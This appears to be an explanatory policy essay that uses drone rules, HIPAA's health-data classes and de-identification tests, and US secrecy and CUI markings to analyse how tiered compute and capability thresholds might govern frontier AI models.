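# Tiered Sensitivity Classification as a Model for Graded AI Capability Oversight

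## What is a tiered classification, and why apply one to AI?

A classification regime is a set of rules that sorts things into classes and attaches duties to each. If the classes are ranked, and higher ones carry stricter duties, each class is a tier. Governments have long used such regimes for information. US officials mark national secrets Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and documents with higher marks may be read by fewer people and must be stored more securely. Privacy law also sorts information. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects identifiable health records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to facts such as a person's religion or health.

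Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers now sort AI models in a similar way, so that the developer of a more dangerous model has to do more to keep it safe. The regimes for classifying information are older and have a longer record of mistakes. That record is useful for AI only to the extent that the two kinds of regime share a structure.

### The five parts of a classification regime

Any such regime, including Britain's rules for small drones, has five parts: the thing it sorts, the test, the person who applies the test, the duties that follow, and the procedure for changing a class.

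The UK classifies drones and model aircraft flown outdoors by weight and, for lighter ones, by whether they have a camera. Anyone who flies one weighing 100 grams or more must first pass a theory test and obtain a Flyer ID, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*. The person responsible for the aircraft must obtain an Operator ID and label the aircraft with it if it weighs at least 250 grams, or at least 100 grams with a camera. Neither ID is compulsory below 100 grams.

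Drone owners, rather than the UK Civil Aviation Authority, work out which rules apply to their drones, helped by the class mark that new models must now have. This is self-classification, in which the regulated party decides which class its own data or system falls in. It costs little to run, but it relies on people knowing the rules. In survey evidence from the Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), only 21% of drone users knew of the 400-foot height limit without a prompt.

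An item's class can change because the item changes or because the line between classes moves, which can take much longer. An owner who attaches a camera to a 150-gram drone moves it into a stricter class immediately. Lowering the threshold for the Flyer ID requirement from 250 grams to 100 grams took more than two years. The UK Civil Aviation Authority opened a consultation in November 2023 and published its recommendations in May 2025, after which the Department for Transport was responsible for the change. The new threshold took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* announced.

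### Categories and tiers

Drones can be ranked by weight, and the value that separates one tier from the next, such as 100 grams, is a cutoff. Drones can also be grouped by whether they have a camera, but these groups are categories, which differ in kind and imply no ranking.

HIPAA and the GDPR rely mostly on categories. HIPAA's duties apply only to identifiable health information held by a clinic, an insurer or one of their contractors. Article 9 of the GDPR lists "special categories" of personal data and does not rank religious belief above or below genetic data. Other personal data still gets the GDPR's general protection, so in effect there are two levels. US secrecy levels, by contrast, are ranked on a single scale by how much damage disclosure would do to national security.

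Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) lies between the two designs. It is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Officials choose from a long list of categories. Most categories share the same baseline handling rules, while some carry further rules from the underlying law.

AI rules use both categories and tiers. A law that lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, works by category, while a law or company policy that sets rising levels of computing power or ability works by tier. Experience with HIPAA mostly shows how hard it is to define a category. Tiers also need a common scale of hazard, so that someone can decide whether a model that helps hackers a great deal belongs above or below one that helps chemists a little.

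### Overbroad and underinclusive rules

A rule is overbroad when it burdens things that pose little of the risk it targets and underinclusive when it misses things that pose that risk, and the same rule can be both.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Correct | Underinclusive |
| **Not hazardous** | Overbroad | Correct |

Most rules put something in all four cells because they use a proxy, a feature that is easy to check and stands in for the hazard. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of the minimum driving age, which is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible but tests only their age. The rule makes some careful fifteen-year-olds wait and lets some reckless adults drive. Moving the cutoff to another age would only trade one kind of error for the other. Whenever a hazardous thing scores lower on the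 proxy than a harmless one, every cutoff gets at least one of them wrong.

The drone rules show the trade-off in lowering a threshold. The UK Civil Aviation Authority found that by 2025 many "highly capable" drones weighed less than 250 grams and could pose a safety and security risk. The old cutoff may once have been right, but the drones on the market had changed. Lowering it to 100 grams brought in those drones along with many harmless ones, and the Authority estimated that up to 500,000 flyers could be affected. Of the people who gave a view in the consultation, 70.1% opposed extending the test to lighter drones, and most of them called it disproportionate. That figure should be discounted somewhat because model aircraft hobbyists sent in 77.1% of the online responses, and their average support for the changes was 13.8%, compared with 46.4% among everyone else.

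Regulators often choose a proxy knowing that it will misclassify some cases. The earlier British rules exempted "toy" drones, a category arguably closer to the rule's purpose, but owners and police could not easily tell which drones were toys, so the Authority recommended a weight threshold instead. The alternative to a proxy is to judge each case individually. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket only drivers above fifty-five miles per hour with one told only to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can avoid the errors of a speed limit, but has far more power, and drivers have less idea of what to expect.

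Schauer also argues that larger classes are more likely to produce errors than smaller ones, which is the basic argument for having several tiers instead of one line. Officials also find it easier to correct an overbroad rule than an underinclusive one. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to claim less authority than one that stretches the sign to cover bears and pigs. Schauer adds that this depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. Still, it suggests that officials can often make an exception to an overbroad rule on the spot, while an underinclusive rule tends to go uncorrected until whoever wrote it changes it.

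### Frontier models, training compute and capability evaluations

The AI tiers discussed here mostly cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and analysing images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, though definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects definitions based on relative capability, on capability plus risk, and on computing power, as well as one that dismisses the term as hype. A rule that defines the frontier by relative capability can stop covering a model once rivals overtake it, even if the model has not changed, whereas a rule with a fixed computing-power threshold would continue to cover it.

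Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Like a drone's weight, compute is a proxy that is easy to check early. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the most suitable metric for a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they call it an imperfect proxy and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, leaving the choice of safeguards to later tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is an even less direct one.

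The link between compute and capability has also weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. More efficient training methods also produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes three tiers of access to AI, would therefore let high compute move a model into a higher tier but never let low compute keep it in a lower one.

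A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, used here to place it in a tier. Testers might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or to answer questions that someone trying to build a weapon would need answered. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards are required. Such testing measures the hazard more directly than compute does, but it is slower and more expensive, and some of it can happen only once the model exists.

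### The case for borrowing

The most obvious reason to grade AI models is that they differ so much. A small teaching model and an autonomous agent that can act on other computers are both "AI", but one set of duties for both would be too heavy for the first or too light for the second. Toh and Jain describe the two mistakes as giving unrestricted access to every new gain in capability and restricting harmless systems out of worry about frontier ones. These are the two error cells of the table, and tiers are an attempt to reduce both.

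Tiers also give people a shared vocabulary. A document marked "Secret" requires known precautions in any US agency, whereas AI companies have written their own danger levels and safeguards. Two proposals aim for a common scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal AI hazard levels modeled on nuclear hazard categories, and the Biosecurity Data Levels would sort the biological data that AI models learn from into five tiers. Some proposals also borrow quite directly from privacy law. More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way sensitive health records are governed, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

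Another reason to use tiers is the shortage of people to check models. A regulator with a few dozen specialists cannot examine every model, but it might examine the top tier properly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP partly for this reason, since only a few companies could carry out training runs of that size at the time, and only once or twice a year. The argument weakens as computing gets cheaper and more developers exceed a fixed cutoff.

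### How a model differs from a record

A record's content stays the same after someone classifies it, though its sensitivity can change because a dull fact can become revealing beside another one. This is a real problem under the GDPR. But a model's abilities themselves change, because developers and users add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model browse the web, run code, keep notes and carry out plans. They also train the model further, which can add skills or strip out protections. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone can download, for less than $200 of computing. A regulator therefore learns little about modified copies from a test of the original. Unlike a drone with a new camera, a modified model can look exactly like the old one until someone tests it again, and nothing ensures that anyone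 does so before people use it.

A model also has many abilities, and they do not all improve together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged", because a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Secret documents are uneven too, but an official can mark each paragraph separately and black out the most sensitive ones before sharing the rest. Developers cannot remove one ability from a model as cleanly, so a single tier has to cover all of its abilities. Toh and Jain would assess each system on four axes (capability, autonomy, the field of use, and its purpose and safety record) and assign the highest tier that any one of them indicates. This makes it harder to miss a hazard, but it is somewhat overbroad, since a model that is dangerous in one respect is subject to all the duties of its tier.

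In practice, the most troublesome difference is that an official can read a document before marking it, but someone has to test a model to discover its abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

What testers learn also depends on how much text they let a model process during a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied this limit, measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens lifted scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though results varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. Scores rose by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert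 knowledge, but by only about 0.3 points on a software repair benchmark and a medical one. Testers therefore cannot apply one standard correction to every score.

The hacking exercises are the most worrying case for anyone assigning tiers. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on them were still improving when they reached the budget of 50 million tokens. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, and a regulator who treats one as a model's maximum will put that model in too low a tier.

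## How does HIPAA decide which health data to protect?

HIPAA's Privacy Rule protects health information only when both its content and its holder qualify. The content must concern someone's past, present or future health, their care or the payment for it, and must identify that person or give a reasonable basis for doing so. The holder must be a "covered entity" or a "business associate". Covered entities are health insurers, healthcare providers that bill or carry out similar transactions electronically, and clearinghouses, which process data passing between the two. Business associates are contractors, such as billing companies, that handle health information for covered entities.

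The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the rule, calls information that meets both conditions protected health information, or PHI. A hospital bill is PHI because it links a name to treatment, according to HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. A phone book is not PHI, and neither is an insurer's statement that the average age of its members is 45. The rule also excludes the employment records that a hospital keeps on its own staff, so a nurse's sick note can be exempt even if the hospital also treats the nurse and must protect those medical records.

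HIPAA uses who holds health data as a proxy for how sensitive it is. This made sense in 1996, when doctors and insurers held most of the medical information worth protecting. Phones and wearable devices have since made the proxy less reliable, much as better small drones undermined Britain's old weight limit.

### One pregnancy, three holders

Suppose a hospital test shows that a woman is pregnant. The result in her chart is PHI. The hospital doesn't have to ask her before using it to treat her, get paid or run its own operations, but it needs her written authorization for most other purposes, such as selling it to a company that makes baby products. The Privacy Rule also allows some disclosures to courts, police and public health agencies without her authorization. If the hospital hires a billing company, that company has to protect the result too.

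She then enters the date of her last period in an app on her phone. The app may hold the same fact, but its developer is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA does not apply. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor writing in Techdirt in September 2026, lists period trackers, internet searches, mail-in DNA tests and wearables among the sources of health data that HIPAA does not cover. A developer that builds an app for a hospital may count as a business associate, so two apps that look identical to the user can end up in different classes. Developers classify themselves, and HHS publishes scenarios to help them.

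The hospital's own record can also leave HIPAA's protection when a patient has it sent to an app. In November 2026, HHS issued a final rule that makes this easier. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that transfers to a "personal health application" will be free and that providers will have 15 days to meet a request for records, down from 30. By definition, no covered entity or business associate manages these apps, so the rule gives patients more control over their records but also makes it easier for those records to leave HIPAA's protection.

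A data broker can learn of the pregnancy without any medical record, because the woman's phone shows repeated visits to a prenatal clinic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has told one data company to stop selling data collected from phones when their owners visited hospitals, dialysis clinics or abortion clinics. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) found that little prevents other companies from selling such data. The broker has the fewest duties of the three, even though it can sell to almost anyone. HIPAA is underinclusive here because its protection depends on who holds the data. Protection under EU law depends on the data's content instead, which requires deciding when an inference counts as health data.

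### The grades inside the regime

Federal rules divide health data into several classes with different duties. Substance-use treatment records come under a separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, which applies alongside HIPAA.

| Class | What it contains | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychotherapy notes** | A therapist's notes on counseling sessions, kept apart from the main record | The patient must authorize most uses and disclosures |
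| **Substance-use records** | Patient records from federally assisted treatment programs | Most disclosures need consent; use against the patient in court needs consent or a court order |
| **Ordinary PHI** | Everything else that meets the two conditions | No authorization for treatment, payment or operations; authorization for most other purposes |
| **Limited data set** | PHI without names and other direct identifiers, but with full dates, towns and ZIP codes | Research, public health or healthcare operations only, under a data use agreement |
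| **De-identified data** | Data that has passed one of two tests | None under the Privacy Rule |

These classes combine two scales. The top two classes depend on how sensitive the content is, and the bottom two on how hard it is to identify the patient. Most health data falls in the middle, where records of a pregnancy, an HIV test and a sprained wrist all get the same basic protection.

Whether a note belongs in the top class also depends on where it is filed. An intimate remark that a therapist writes in the main chart is ordinary PHI, and diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and treatment plans never count as psychotherapy notes. Substance-use records have their own special class, and hospital groups long argued that its strict consent rules kept doctors who were about to prescribe opioids from learning about a patient's addiction treatment. In 2024 HHS moved Part 2 closer to HIPAA by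 letting patients give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations.

The limited data set is HIPAA's closest equivalent to a middle tier of identifiability. It is more useful to researchers than de-identified data, but they must sign an agreement that restricts its use and forbids them to identify anyone in it.

### Two routes to de-identification

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record, and a hospital may choose either. The simpler one, called Safe Harbor, requires it to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

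- names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints;
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- places smaller than a state, with an exception for some partial ZIP codes;
- dates more specific than a year, and exact ages over 89;
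- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Under the ZIP code exception, the hospital can keep the first three digits of the patient's code if the areas sharing those digits have more than 20,000 residents in total. Otherwise it must replace the digits with 000. Seventeen prefixes fell at or below the cutoff in the 2000 census, including 036 and 821, though HHS tells hospitals to use newer figures when the Census Bureau publishes them.

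A patient born on 14 March 1992 who lives in ZIP code 02138 and gave birth on 3 June 2026 would become a patient born in 1992 who lives in a ZIP code starting with 021 and gave birth in 2026. The record would still contain her diagnoses and treatment. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify her from what is left, which HHS interprets as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital would fail this test if it left "former president of the State University" in a record, but not merely because it had read studies of re-identification.

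The other route, expert determination, replaces the list with a judgment. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of the anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if that recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. HHS describes a typical process:

1. The expert looks for details that are stable, distinctive and available elsewhere alongside names. A birth date is all three. A blood glucose reading changes and rarely appears in public.
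2. The expert deletes risky values, replaces them with broader ones or shifts them slightly. A common goal is *k*-anonymity, which means that each record could belong to at least *k* people.
3. The expert reassesses the risk, repeats the changes if necessary, and documents the methods and results.

HHS sets no number for "very small", no universal value of *k* and no required qualification for the expert. Determinations do not have to expire, although some experts set a time limit because computing power and public data change. This flexibility lets experts account for local conditions. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert could reasonably consider the same data riskier in North Carolina. The flexibility also means that the hospital picks its own expert and that HHS sees the analysis only if it asks. In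 Schauer's example of the two police officers, Safe Harbor corresponds to the speed limit and expert determination to the instruction to ensure safe driving.

### How often can people be re-identified?

The most famous re-identification happened before HIPAA's standard existed. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts shared insurance claims on 135,000 patients with their names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and matched it to the claims by date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. She found the record of the governor, William Weld. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that the claims would have failed Safe Harbor because all three fields were intact.

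A match of this kind is also uncertain, since a voter list leaves out people who have not registered, and one of them might share Weld's details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how uncertain it was. Let *p* be the probability that a random person has a given combination of details, and *n* the size of the population. The probability that nobody else shares those details is

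(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

and the probability that a match is correct is

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / (*np*).

The second figure is higher because someone guessing between two candidates is still right half the time. For Weld the two figures were 58% and 77%. If the claims had also shown that he had five children, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being correct.

Rocher and colleagues then estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. They based this figure on a statistical model of how attributes occur together, which they tested on 210 populations. Of the people the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 7% on average were not. The result is strong evidence that releasing only a sample of a population does not hide the people in it, but it is weaker evidence about HIPAA. The model's basic attributes include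 full birth dates and ZIP codes, and an attacker would still need another file that linked the 15 attributes to names. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, all of which Safe Harbor allows, is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. With full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, the share is over 50%.

El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 actual re-identification attacks. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of records, or 34% in the attacks on health data, but the confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74%. In 12 of the 14 cases the data did not meet any existing standard, so the averages mostly reflect poor de-identification. Only one attack used health data that met HIPAA's standard. HHS had commissioned it, and the investigators correctly identified two of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. The reviewers have a stake in the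 subject, since they disclosed in El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), *Correction*, that they all consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics.

The design of the HHS test helps explain its low figure. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, the team compared hospital admission records with a marketing file of 30,000 records and found 20 suspected matches, only two of which were correct. This attack could not identify patients missing from the marketing file, but a better-informed one might have.

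Later researchers used richer outside information. Sweeney and colleagues (2017), in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, took data from an environmental health study that included details of participants' homes. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2017), in *Re-Identification of Maine and Vermont Health Data*, matched statewide hospital data to people named in news stories, then repeated the matching after reducing the data to the Safe Harbor standard.

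| Test on data meeting Safe Harbor | Outside information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **HHS-commissioned test** | Marketing file | 2 of 15,000 records (0.013%) |
| **Sweeney and colleagues** | Housing details | 8 of 32 participants in one community (25%) |
| **Yoo and colleagues, Maine** | News stories | 8 matches (about 3% of names) |
| **Yoo and colleagues, Vermont** | News stories | 5 of 47 names (10.6%) |

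The percentages are not directly comparable because the HHS test counted every record in the file, while Yoo and colleagues counted only people whose hospital visits had made the news. Those patients are easier to find than most, and a unique match is not always correct. The housing study is also small. Still, the tests together suggest that Safe Harbor works well against an attacker who has only demographic data, but much less well against one who knows something else about the patient. Sweeney explains why in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. Any unique combination of details, demographic or not, can connect a named dataset to a de-identified one if it appears in both.

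Wearables make such combinations more common. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, a machine-learning program used movement data and demographic details to match about 95% of adults in a national survey across different days of the week. With only age, sex and movement, it matched 32%. An attacker would need an activity record with a name attached, but companies that make fitness trackers may well have one.

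Restricting access is another way to protect patients. The Harvard Gazette reports that Sweeney had earlier matched hospital data from Washington State to local newspaper stories and re-identified 43% of the people in those stories. The state then tightened its rules. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* says that anyone can still get a redacted version by paying $50 and signing an agreement, but only applicants who pass a review can get all the original fields.

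### Alternatives to a single cutoff

Under HIPAA, data that passes either de-identification test loses all the Privacy Rule's protection at once. A hospital may sell it or publish it, and does not have to make recipients promise not to identify anyone. The law professors Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove propose a more gradual system in Bloomberg Law's *Defining 'Personal Data' in the European Union and U.S* (2014). They would sort all personal data, not only health data, into three levels:

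- *Identified* data singles out a specific person, or carries a substantial risk of doing so. All the usual privacy duties apply, including limits on collection and use, security, and people's rights to see and correct their data.
- *Identifiable* data could be linked to a person, but probably will not be. Some duties apply.
- *Non-identifiable* data carries only a remote risk, and no privacy duties apply.

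Schwartz and Solove leave full access and correction rights out of the middle level because a company would have to keep track of whose data it held in order to show it to them, which would make the data more identifiable. They endorse an FTC approach under which a company that de-identifies data must publicly commit not to re-identify it and must bind its buyers by contract to do the same. Obligations would then follow the data after a sale, as they do with HIPAA's limited data set. But the levels depend on context and how likely identification is, so companies would have to make many more judgments like those of HIPAA's experts, and would have an incentive to choose the lower level.

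The US Justice Department took a different approach in its 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data. The rule prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of data about Americans. It applies to genomic data on more than 100 people, biometric data on more than 1,000, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, and basic identifiers for more than 100,000. Sellers must add up their deals over 12 months, so splitting a dataset into small batches does not avoid the rule.

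The rule covers data above these thresholds even if the seller has de-identified or encrypted it. HIPAA would let a company remove all 18 identifiers from 50,000 patient records and sell them freely, but selling the same file to a Chinese data firm would generally be illegal under this rule. The Justice Department was worried that foreign intelligence services, which can combine a file with many others, may be able to identify patients when an ordinary buyer could not. The number of people is still only a proxy for risk, since records on 9,000 patients near a military base could be more useful to a spy than records on 11,000 patients elsewhere. The department partly addressed this by setting no minimum for certain data linked to government staff or sensitive sites.

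### Moving the boundary

After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, HHS tried to add a new kind of protection that depended on why someone wanted health data, as well as on what the data contained. It published the *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* in April 2024. Jenner & Block's *The Department of Health and Human Services Issues HIPAA Final Rule* explains that the rule barred covered entities and business associates from disclosing PHI in response to certain requests about reproductive care. The ban mainly concerned attempts to investigate or punish people for care that was lawful where they received it.

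The rule lasted about a year. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck it down, finding that HHS had exceeded its legal authority and limited states' ability to enforce their own laws, according to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*. The woman's hospital record became ordinary PHI again. The rule had never covered her app or the data broker, because HHS could regulate only the holders that HIPAA names.

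Other authorities have tried to fill that gap. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers consumer health data outside HIPAA, including health facts that a company infers from other information, and restricts location tracking around clinics. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) describes a revision that applies the rule to apps that share data without authorization. The rule is narrower than HIPAA because it mostly requires notice after the fact. The HIPAA Journal notes that the rule had existed for more than a decade before the FTC first enforced it, against the discount drug service GoodRx and the maker of the ovulation tracker Premom.

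Congress may go further and create HIPAA-like rules for data from apps and wearables. A Senate committee approved a bill to do so in August 2026, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*. The committee removed a provision that would have made health apps tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by Sahha, a health-data company that the bill could affect.

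### When HIPAA is cited to refuse lawful requests

Some staff make the opposite error and cite HIPAA to withhold information that it lets them share. Doctors may discuss a patient with other doctors treating that patient. They may usually talk to relatives involved in the patient's care if the patient does not object, and they may warn others of a serious and imminent threat. After a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, a federal report to the president found that confusion about privacy laws, including HIPAA, was hindering lawful information sharing. The confusion extends to organizations that HIPAA does not cover. In 2021 HHS explained in guidance that the Privacy Rule does not stop shops or employers from asking people whether they have had a COVID-19 vaccine.

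Hospital staff often apply HIPAA more broadly than its text requires, even though Schauer's guide dog example suggests that people readily make exceptions to an overbroad rule. This is probably because a wrongful disclosure can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary refusal usually has no consequences for the hospital. HHS has tried to change this for patients who request their own records by bringing more than 50 cases since 2019 against providers that refused or delayed access. Those cases do not show how often staff cited HIPAA as the excuse, or how many refusals never led to a complaint.

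HHS has also accepted that some Privacy Rule standards may discourage patients' access to records and the coordination of their care, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December 2026 review by Congress's audit office. The November 2026 rule, which takes effect on 19 January 2027, is meant to help by halving the deadline for providing records. Alder (2026) calculates in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS took five years, 11 months and six days to get from proposal to final rule.

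## How does the US government classify and mark its own information?

Government officials decide which category their information falls in and mark the document to show it, whereas HIPAA mostly leaves hospitals and app developers to work out the category of their own data. The officials follow three sets of rules: the secrecy levels, a separate law for nuclear data, and the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI).

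### The secrecy levels

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, signed in December 2009, sets out the current levels. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526* (2010) differ by only a word or two.

| Level | Harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure |
|---|---|
| **Top Secret** | Exceptionally grave damage |
| **Secret** | Serious damage |
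| **Confidential** | Damage |

The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, but the order gives no scale for measuring it in lives, money or anything else. Two careful officials could disagree about whether losing one informant is "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations, so officials must check the subject before choosing a tier. They may not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. They may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together the facts reveal something damaging.

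Under the order, officials must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt that it needs to be secret, and must choose the lower level if they doubt which one applies. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's publications site, the first rule does not give anyone a right to go to court.

### Original and derivative classification

The first decision that a piece of information is secret is called original classification. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they appoint can make it. There were 2,362 of these officials in fiscal year 2011, the fewest on record at that point, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). They often put their decisions into classification guides, which might state that a certain radar's range is Secret until 2040.

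Everyone else classifies derivatively. An analyst who mentions the radar's range in a briefing marks that paragraph Secret and the whole briefing at least Secret, then copies the declassification date from the guide, without judging the harm again. Agencies reported about 127,000 original decisions in fiscal 2011 and about 92 million derivative ones, or more than 700 for each original. The ratio is rough because many agencies sampled a few weeks of work and scaled up. Even so, nearly all classification decisions are derivative, so one overbroad line in a guide can spread to thousands of documents even when everyone follows the guide correctly.

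The original classifier also chooses a date or event for the classification to end. The default is ten years, and the usual maximum is 25. infoDOCKET reports that agencies chose ten years or less in 70% of their original decisions in fiscal 2011. At 25 years, historically valuable records lose their classification automatically unless an agency has an approved reason to keep them secret, such as protecting an informant. An agency that wants more time therefore has to act, whereas under most classification regimes an item stays in its class until someone moves it.

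### Nuclear data that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, by contrast classifies information automatically, without anyone having to decide that a new fact is secret. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the class. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created Restricted Data, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department applied the law to parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

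This default protects discoveries that no official has examined yet. It is also deliberately overbroad, because harmless data in these fields stays secret until a reviewer finds that release would pose no undue risk. The 25-year rule does not apply. The nearest AI equivalent would be a law that puts every new frontier model in the top tier until tests justify moving it down.

It is uncertain whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately created data as "born secret." In 1979 the government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

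### From office labels to CUI

Agencies also hold much information that is sensitive but not classified, such as Social Security numbers and weaknesses in power plants. For decades they invented their own labels for it, including "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified", and set their own rules. Obama's Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010) called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Documents were marked inconsistently, some agencies restricted sharing more than necessary, and outsiders often could not see the policies.

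The order replaced these labels with Controlled Unclassified Information and put the National Archives in charge. The Archives gave the job to its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which also oversees the secrecy levels. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set out the detailed regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, almost six years after the order.

ISOO keeps a public registry of CUI categories. To add one, an agency must point to a law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or permits it to control that kind of information, and ISOO must approve the request. Tax returns qualify because the Internal Revenue Code makes them confidential, but a manager's wish to keep a memo inside the office is not enough to create a category. ISOO has made a limited exception by listing some Homeland Security categories provisionally. The Federation of American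 Scientists' *DNI Tries to Abort Controlled Unclassified Info Policy* counts more than 100 categories, including export-controlled data and privacy information.

This entry test is good at stopping officials from inventing labels, but it is based on legal authority, not hazard. An old statute can keep fairly harmless information in the registry. Information that poses a new hazard, such as a new class of biological data for training AI models, can't be added until a law or policy covers it, unless it fits an existing category.

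The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* divides the categories into two groups. Information is CUI Basic if the underlying law calls for protection without giving specific handling rules, and agencies then apply a uniform set of controls. It is CUI Specified if the law does give specific handling rules, as it does for tax returns, and the Basic controls still apply to anything those rules don't cover. The Specified rules may be stricter than the Basic ones or merely different, so Specified is not a higher tier.

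| | Secrecy levels | Restricted Data | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why information qualifies** | An official expects disclosure to damage national security | It concerns nuclear weapons, materials or energy | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls |
| **Structure** | Three tiers | One category, with the three secrecy levels inside it | More than 100 categories |
| **When protection ends** | On a set date or event, unless an agency wins an extension | When officials declassify it | When an agency lifts the controls |

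### One drawing, from mark to security duties

Suppose the Air Force hires a small machine shop to make a landing-gear bracket and sends it a technical drawing.

1. The Air Force office running the program decides that the drawing is "controlled technical information", a CUI category for technical data with a military or space use. It puts "CUI" at the top and bottom of each page and adds a box that names the responsible office, the category and the permitted recipients.
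2. The contract contains a standard Pentagon clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The shop must protect the drawing on its computers and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.
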